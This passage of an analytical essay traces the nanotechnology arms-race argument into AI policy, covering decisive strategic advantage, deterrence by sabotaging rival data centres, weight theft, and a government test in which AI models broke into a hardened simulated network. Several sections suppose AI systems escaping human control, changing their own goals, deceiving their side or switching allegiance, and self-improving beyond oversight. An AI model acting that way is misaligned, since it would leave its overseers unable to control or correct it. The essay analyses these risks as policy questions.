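Phoenix and Treder described their remedies briefly and admitted that they were preliminary. The most concrete was a research organisation that would develop defences and publish everything it found. States could then protect themselves without secret weapons programmes, and some scientists who would otherwise have designed weapons might join the organisation. But an attacker could also read the published designs. Phoenix and Treder said that nobody yet knew whether defence would be easier than attack, and by 2014 Phoenix thought that attack would be much easier.

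They also suggested giving civilians prefabricated blocks without the dangerous functions, instead of nanofactories. This was more cautious than their 2003 plan, because civilians would have no factory to break into. For governments, they proposed either designing new institutions that could hold central power without becoming oppressive or making existing ones more trustworthy. They conceded that both ideas had serious practical problems.

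Phoenix later changed his mind about how to develop the technology, according to notes of his conversation with GiveWell. He now thought that open, piecemeal work by academics and hobbyists would be safer than a large government project. Progress would be slower, the military would not be in charge, and no country would be likely to get far enough ahead to tempt it or its rivals into war. His new view follows well from the first-mover argument, in which the danger comes from a long lead that nobody else can see.

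### The missed forecast

The Center's case for urgency depended on how soon it expected molecular manufacturing to arrive. Treder (2008) recalled in *CRN at Five Years Old* that the Center had at first said the technology might arrive by 2010, would probably arrive by 2015 and would "almost certainly" arrive by 2020. By early 2008 it had made these dates about five years later, placing near-certainty between 2020 and 2025. Treder was not discouraged, and believed that the Center had won the argument about feasibility and that mainstream scientists were bringing their own estimates closer to the Center's.

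Phoenix and Treder's forecast in their 2008 chapter was more careful. They thought it technically plausible that molecular manufacturing would arrive before 2020 if growing recognition of its value led to a programme costing $100 million to $1 billion, starting around 2010. No such programme appeared. In 2014 Phoenix put spending on the technology at about $1 million a year, not counting any secret project. Spread over ten years, the programme would have cost ten to a hundred times as much a year. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative had a budget of more than $1.5 billion for 2015, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort on molecular manufacturing anywhere.

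People in the field disagreed about why progress had been slow. Phoenix blamed scepticism and professional self-interest. He said leaders of mainstream nanotechnology had turned against molecular manufacturing because they feared that talk of its dangers would make politicians cut their funding. If so, warnings like the Center's may have helped to delay the technology. The physicist Richard Jones thought the main reason was that the science was hard.

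### Later reviews

Open Philanthropy's 2015 review drew mainly on interviews with five people. Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous form of the technology could arrive within a decade, given enough money and agreement on how to proceed. Jones and the other two scientists expected it to take longer. The interviewees thought a sudden leap would be very unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless it came from a secret project. They disagreed about how plausible such a project was. Early warning would shorten any lead, because rivals could start work before the first nanofactory was finished.

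Umbrello and Baum tried to weigh all the likely effects on society. In their abstract, they count nuclear disarmament as a military benefit and violence by rogue states and terrorists as a military harm. In the paper, they say the two might cancel out and only "tentatively" expect the benefit to be larger. They reason that armed forces increasingly want precise weapons with small warheads, but these weapons are expensive. Cheap manufacturing would let Russia and the United States rely on them and give up nuclear weapons, removing the risk of a nuclear winter. They also argue that few groups want to cause destruction on a global scale, and that better surveillance would help to catch those that do.

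This does not answer Phoenix and Treder, because Umbrello and Baum say almost nothing about how fast an arsenal could grow or whether a short lead would tempt its holder to attack. Nuclear disarmament might even make the first-mover problem worse by removing a threat that could deter the leader from attacking. Umbrello and Baum's account of what armed forces want also looks weaker than it did in 2018, since China has more than doubled its nuclear warheads since then.

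In 2022 the researcher Ben Snodin roughly estimated a 4 to 5 per cent chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040, and a 20 to 70 per cent chance that it is possible at all, according to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. He stressed that these estimates were unstable. Much of the 4 to 5 per cent came from the possibility that very powerful AI would arrive first and speed up the research. He put the chance of nanotechnology arriving by 2040 without such help at 1 to 2 per cent.

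### The state of the technology in 2026

Laboratory work has advanced since those reviews. CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, has used a scanning tunnelling microscope to build with molecular tools, each designed to do one chemical job. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) reported placing carbon on silicon this way in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. Sceptics had long objected that a tool able to grip an atom would not be able to let go of it. Instead of gripping atoms, the company's tool carries two carbon atoms as part of its own structure, as Future Timeline (2026) explained. When the tool meets a prepared spot on the silicon, the carbon bonds there, and the tool's link to the carbon breaks as it pulls away.

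The company's researchers have also removed chosen hydrogen and silicon atoms and joined carbon atoms to one another by repeating such steps, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*. This is real progress on the part that Phoenix assumed in the 2003 factory design, but it is still very far from a factory. The work takes place in an ultra-high vacuum, mostly at about 4 degrees above absolute zero, as the forum post *Teaching Atoms to Bond* noted. Nobody has built a molecular machine that makes another, and the arms race argument depends on a whole factory that can do so.

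The company's history is also relevant to how visible such a programme would be. In Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a researcher at the company described a long period in which patent applications replaced journal articles. Anyone could read the applications, but an observer had to know where to look. A government with a reason to hide its work could presumably make it harder to find.

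### What the missed date shows

The Center was wrong to be almost certain of success by 2020, and wrong again to move the date to 2025. The forecast in the 2008 chapter is harder to judge because nobody funded the programme. But Phoenix and Treder had expected growing recognition to bring in the money, so they misjudged how persuasive their case would be. They probably also underestimated the difficulty of the engineering. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that aimed to build a nanofactory, knew of no comprehensive description of an experimental route to one until 2025, after the Center had set its dates.

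The argument about war remains untested, because it concerns what states would do if they had nanofactories, and no government has ever had one. The delay makes the danger less urgent and may also make it smaller. Phoenix and Treder wrote that if molecular manufacturing came as late as 2040 or 2050, it would have less impact because other technologies would already have achieved many of its strengths. They thought such a long delay was implausible, but by Snodin's estimate it is much more likely than not.

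## The same argument applied to AI (1997 to 2026)

The arms race argument may not depend on molecular manufacturing. Near the end of his 1997 paper, Gubrud wrote that advanced AI could lead to essentially the same dilemmas, even if assemblers turned out to be unworkable. He thought that people, more than materials or technology, set the scale of arms production. Engineers and soldiers get tired, make mistakes, go home at night and sometimes refuse to fight, and in the Cold War this limited how fast new weapons appeared. A machine that could replace a human brain in any job, from running a mine to planning a battle, would remove that limit. Its owner could copy the software without the twenty years it takes to raise and educate a person. Gubrud added that a fully automated production system can by definition make another one, though conventional factories would copy themselves much more slowly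 than molecular machines.

Gubrud called such machines "advanced artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalled that he used "artificial general intelligence" as the title of a 2005 book at a colleague's suggestion, and learned only later that Gubrud had already used the term.

Gubrud's worst case was an arms race in which assemblers arrived at the same time as advanced AI or after it. Early assemblers would give the world time to get used to factories that copy themselves, while late ones might go from breakthrough to mass deployment too fast for anyone to control. Snodin's estimate for 2040 relied largely on AI arriving first, the order Gubrud feared.

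Altmann raised a different worry in 2006. He imagined a superior intelligence that could defeat an enemy by deception, perhaps without killing anyone, and asked why it should keep obeying the humans on its own side. An enemy might also reprogram a military AI or persuade it to change sides, or the AI might change its own goals. Gubrud had mentioned the argument that machines would inevitably escape human control, but he was more frightened of a technology "committed to warfare and divided against itself". Neither man made loss of control a step in his argument about races, and both generally assumed that the winner would control what it had built.

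### Bostrom and the decisive lead

The winner of an AI race might gain what is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom thought the leading project would probably gain one if AI went very quickly from about human level to far beyond it. He also described a "risk-race to the bottom", in which competing teams neglect safety to get ahead.

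Bostrom knew the nanotechnology writers' work. He co-edited the volume that contains Phoenix and Treder's chapter, and he thanks Drexler in *Superintelligence* for discussions and help. His earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) discussed nanotechnology and machine intelligence side by side. It grew out of a talk at a Foresight gathering, according to the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. The nanotechnology writers therefore probably had some influence on him, although nuclear strategists had worried about decisive leads long before any of them.

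In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace 2014), an online discussion of this chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a small project could get so far ahead. He argued that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. A company that grew rich this way would probably have its assets confiscated long before it could take over. He made an exception for the case where the ability to do AI research suddenly became the most important resource, since a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could then end up with 90 per cent. Without such a rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. This is a good objection to stories about a company in a garage, but it is weaker when applied to the United States or China, which already have a large share of the world's resources.

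By 2024 the idea had become policy advice. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would bring a military advantage perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. He wanted the democracies to keep a comfortable lead, partly because he thought a tight race would be the most dangerous kind. Drexler had given much the same advice in 1986, and Aschenbrenner's version has the same drawback, which is that the Chinese government can read it too. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that the case for racing rests on several unstated premises, including that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage. Someone could accept that premise and still think racing is a mistake, because a rival that expects to lose might attack before the race is over.

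### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expected rivals to try to stop a state racing towards superintelligence, and hoped that this threat would keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They reasoned that rivals have a motive to stop the project because the state could dominate them if it succeeds, and would endanger everybody if it loses control of the AI.

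They also have the means to stop a rival's project. Spies can find out what it is doing, and insiders or hackers can secretly sabotage the training of a model. If that fails, a state can openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, then fire missiles at the data centre, then threaten other targets. Burying the data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could attack it during construction. A government that understands this will not try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues called the result mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

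Their 52 references include no nanotechnology writers. They drew on nuclear history, including American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. Still, some of their ideas closely resemble those of nanotechnology writers. One of their possible "superweapons" is a transparent ocean that reveals the position of nuclear submarines, and Gubrud had expected cheap sensors to produce one.

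The two arguments differ on who attacks and when. In Phoenix and Treder's argument, the leader strikes after it has built a nanofactory, to stop others from building one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the laggards strike before the leader has finished. Such a threat can deter only if the laggards can find the project and damage it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explicitly requires that each side have enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage.

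*Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising but doubts that it will last. AI may improve surveillance and computer security so much that hackers and insiders can no longer sabotage a rival's project. Only missiles could then stop it, a situation the paper calls "dangerously unstable". A government would have to bomb a nuclear-armed rival or accept the rival's lead. If it saw this coming, it would have reason to attack while quieter methods still worked, much as a general with vulnerable missiles has reason to fire them early.

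Hendrycks and colleagues wanted states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had restricted missile defences. But they also wanted companies to protect their models from terrorists and thieves, and good protection against thieves would keep out many saboteurs. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which helps hackers keep their sabotage secret. But a government that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary fault has received no warning, and the saboteur cannot be sure how much damage was done.

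### When the winner loses control

A nanofactory would make what its owner told it to make, but an AI that does most of the work of improving AI might not stay under anyone's control. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a state would probably lose control if it let the process run at full speed. They recalled that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, would accept a risk of at most three in a million that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They feared governments in an AI race might accept a risk above 10 per cent.

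This danger may not discourage racing. Suppose a government values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and an uncontrolled AI at −C. If the government goes ahead, it loses control with probability q and otherwise wins, so the expected value is (1 − q) − qC. If it gives way, its rival goes ahead and loses control with probability r, so the expected value is −rC. When q and r are equal, C cancels out, and going ahead is better by 1 − q however bad losing control would be.

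The danger gives a government a reason to give way only if its own project is riskier than its rival's would be, or if giving way would persuade the rival to stop too. For example, if q is 0.2 and r is 0.1, giving way is better when C is greater than 8. An agreement that slows both sides is more valuable here than in the nanotechnology case, because it also protects each government from its own mistakes.

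### How much a lead is worth

The formula for the value of a head start, 2^(L/T) for a lead L and a doubling time T, applies to computers as well as nanofactories. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, doubling about every five and a half months. Epoch expected the pace to slow.

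Research skill has grown faster on one measure. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn reported that AI models' efficiency in choosing experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, so the test measured judgement about what to try.

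| What doubles | Doubling time | Value of a three-month lead | Lead worth about 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to run AI agents | 5.5 months | 1.5 to 1 | 4.5 years |
| Efficiency in choosing experiments | 3 months | 2 to 1 | 2.5 years |
| The same efficiency, if progress were ten times as fast | 9 days | 1,000 to 1 | 3 months |
| Nanofactories, on Phoenix and Treder's guess | 3 days | 1 billion to 1 | 30 days |

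These ratios are illustrations, and none of them measures military strength. Being twice as good at choosing experiments does not make an army twice as strong. Epoch's figure covers all the world's chips, so a country's share depends on how many it can buy.

A lead of 1.5 or 2 to 1 is far smaller than the leads in the nanotechnology argument, but AI that improves AI could widen it. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of a tenfold speed-up, which would compress a decade of AI development into a year. A three-month lead would then equal a lead of two and a half years today. Daniel Kokotajlo had argued in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that a lead could become decisive even without a sudden jump. He considered the objection that rivals would speed up too. By the formula, a rival that speeds up three months later stops falling further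 behind, but it does not catch up until the leader hits a limit or somebody steals the leader's work.

The tenfold case may never happen, because experiments need chips and electricity, and faster thinking does not produce these ten times faster. An AI laboratory also cannot build weapons. To close Gubrud's loop, machines would have to run the mines, chip plants and arms factories, and build their own replacements as they wore out.

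### Arrival together

AI companies have reached important results within days or hours of each other, which fits Gubrud's expectation that rivals would arrive at about the same time. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the difficulty of algebraic calculations, open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. On 5 December the two companies announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that both had been testing unreleased models.

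Both companies are American, so these results are weak evidence about the gap between countries. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide better evidence. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The gap may be wider, because the leading American companies have stronger unreleased models. It may also be wider in the skills that matter most in a conflict; in October, Epoch AI estimated that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

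A gap this short makes Phoenix and Treder's first-mover inference hard to sustain, because no AI laboratory could reasonably believe that it is alone.

### What a rival can see

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment. That much electricity could run about 19,000 one-kilogram nanofactories, each copying itself in four hours. Hendrycks and colleagues thought satellites would easily detect an undeclared data centre, so an AI project on this scale gives rivals far more warning than a secret nanofactory would.

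But a satellite cannot show whether the chips in a building are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. The public learned about the cryptographic discoveries only because the companies and governments chose to talk about them, and the companies are still withholding the methods.

A finished model is also much easier to hide than the site that produced it. It is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file gets the results of the whole training run. Running the model still takes chips, but far fewer than training it did. Theft could therefore erase a lead in models but not a lead in computing power. It would also make the threat of sabotage a weaker deterrent, because destroying a data centre does not destroy copies kept elsewhere.

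Altmann (2017), in *New Military Technology, International Security and Preventive Arms Control*, listed AI and robotics among the technological revolutions that would make arms control harder to verify. Several of them would let people make things in small, inconspicuous facilities, using software they might download. He thought limits on military use of these technologies would require inspections at any time, in nearly all countries. Training the largest AI models is easier to monitor than production in such small facilities, as long as it needs hundreds of megawatts in one place.

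### Chips and power

AI currently makes countries depend on a few suppliers, whereas nanofactories would make them self-sufficient. No state can double its stock of AI chips in three days using only solar power and what it has within its borders. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and Taiwan is central to their production. The International Energy Agency has found that slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting the growth of data centres (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026).

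Unlike molecular manufacturing, AI depends on advanced chips, which slows any build-up and lets suppliers hold a rival back. It is less clear whether this dependence makes war less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, and want the United States to make more of them at home in case of a conflict over Taiwan. If China also makes more of its own chips, the two countries will depend less on each other. In the meantime, a government that fears losing access to Taiwan's factories has one more reason to fight over the island.

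### Attack and defence

Altmann could only guess whether attack or defence would win, but researchers can now test this for AI, at least in computer networks. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The network was hardened and had no planted weaknesses, and both models did original security research to get in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

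The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the test, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended. The test shows that a break-in which once needed rare experts can now be done cheaply, but not how the same models would fare against defenders who also use AI to find and repair weaknesses. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, defenders have about that long to repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar skills.

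For now, cheap network break-ins probably make the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project more believable. They also put sabotage within reach of more governments and of criminals, so a state whose training run fails will have more suspects and be more likely to blame the wrong one. Being able to break into company networks does not give a state a disarming first strike. It would still have to find all of a rival's missile submarines at once, and nothing in these results suggests that AI can do that yet.

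### The British proposal

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, set out Britain's plan to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Such self-improvement could turn a three-month lead into a very large one.

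The proposal deals most directly with loss of control, the danger Gubrud and Altmann mentioned only in passing. Disclosure and independent checks could also give governments some information about each other's projects, so they could rely less on spies. But it is a plan for principles and, like the United Nations decision on autonomous weapons nine days earlier, leaves the hard bargaining for later. The announced topics do not include a limit on the computing power a country may use to train a single model, although inspectors could check that more easily than almost anything else about AI.
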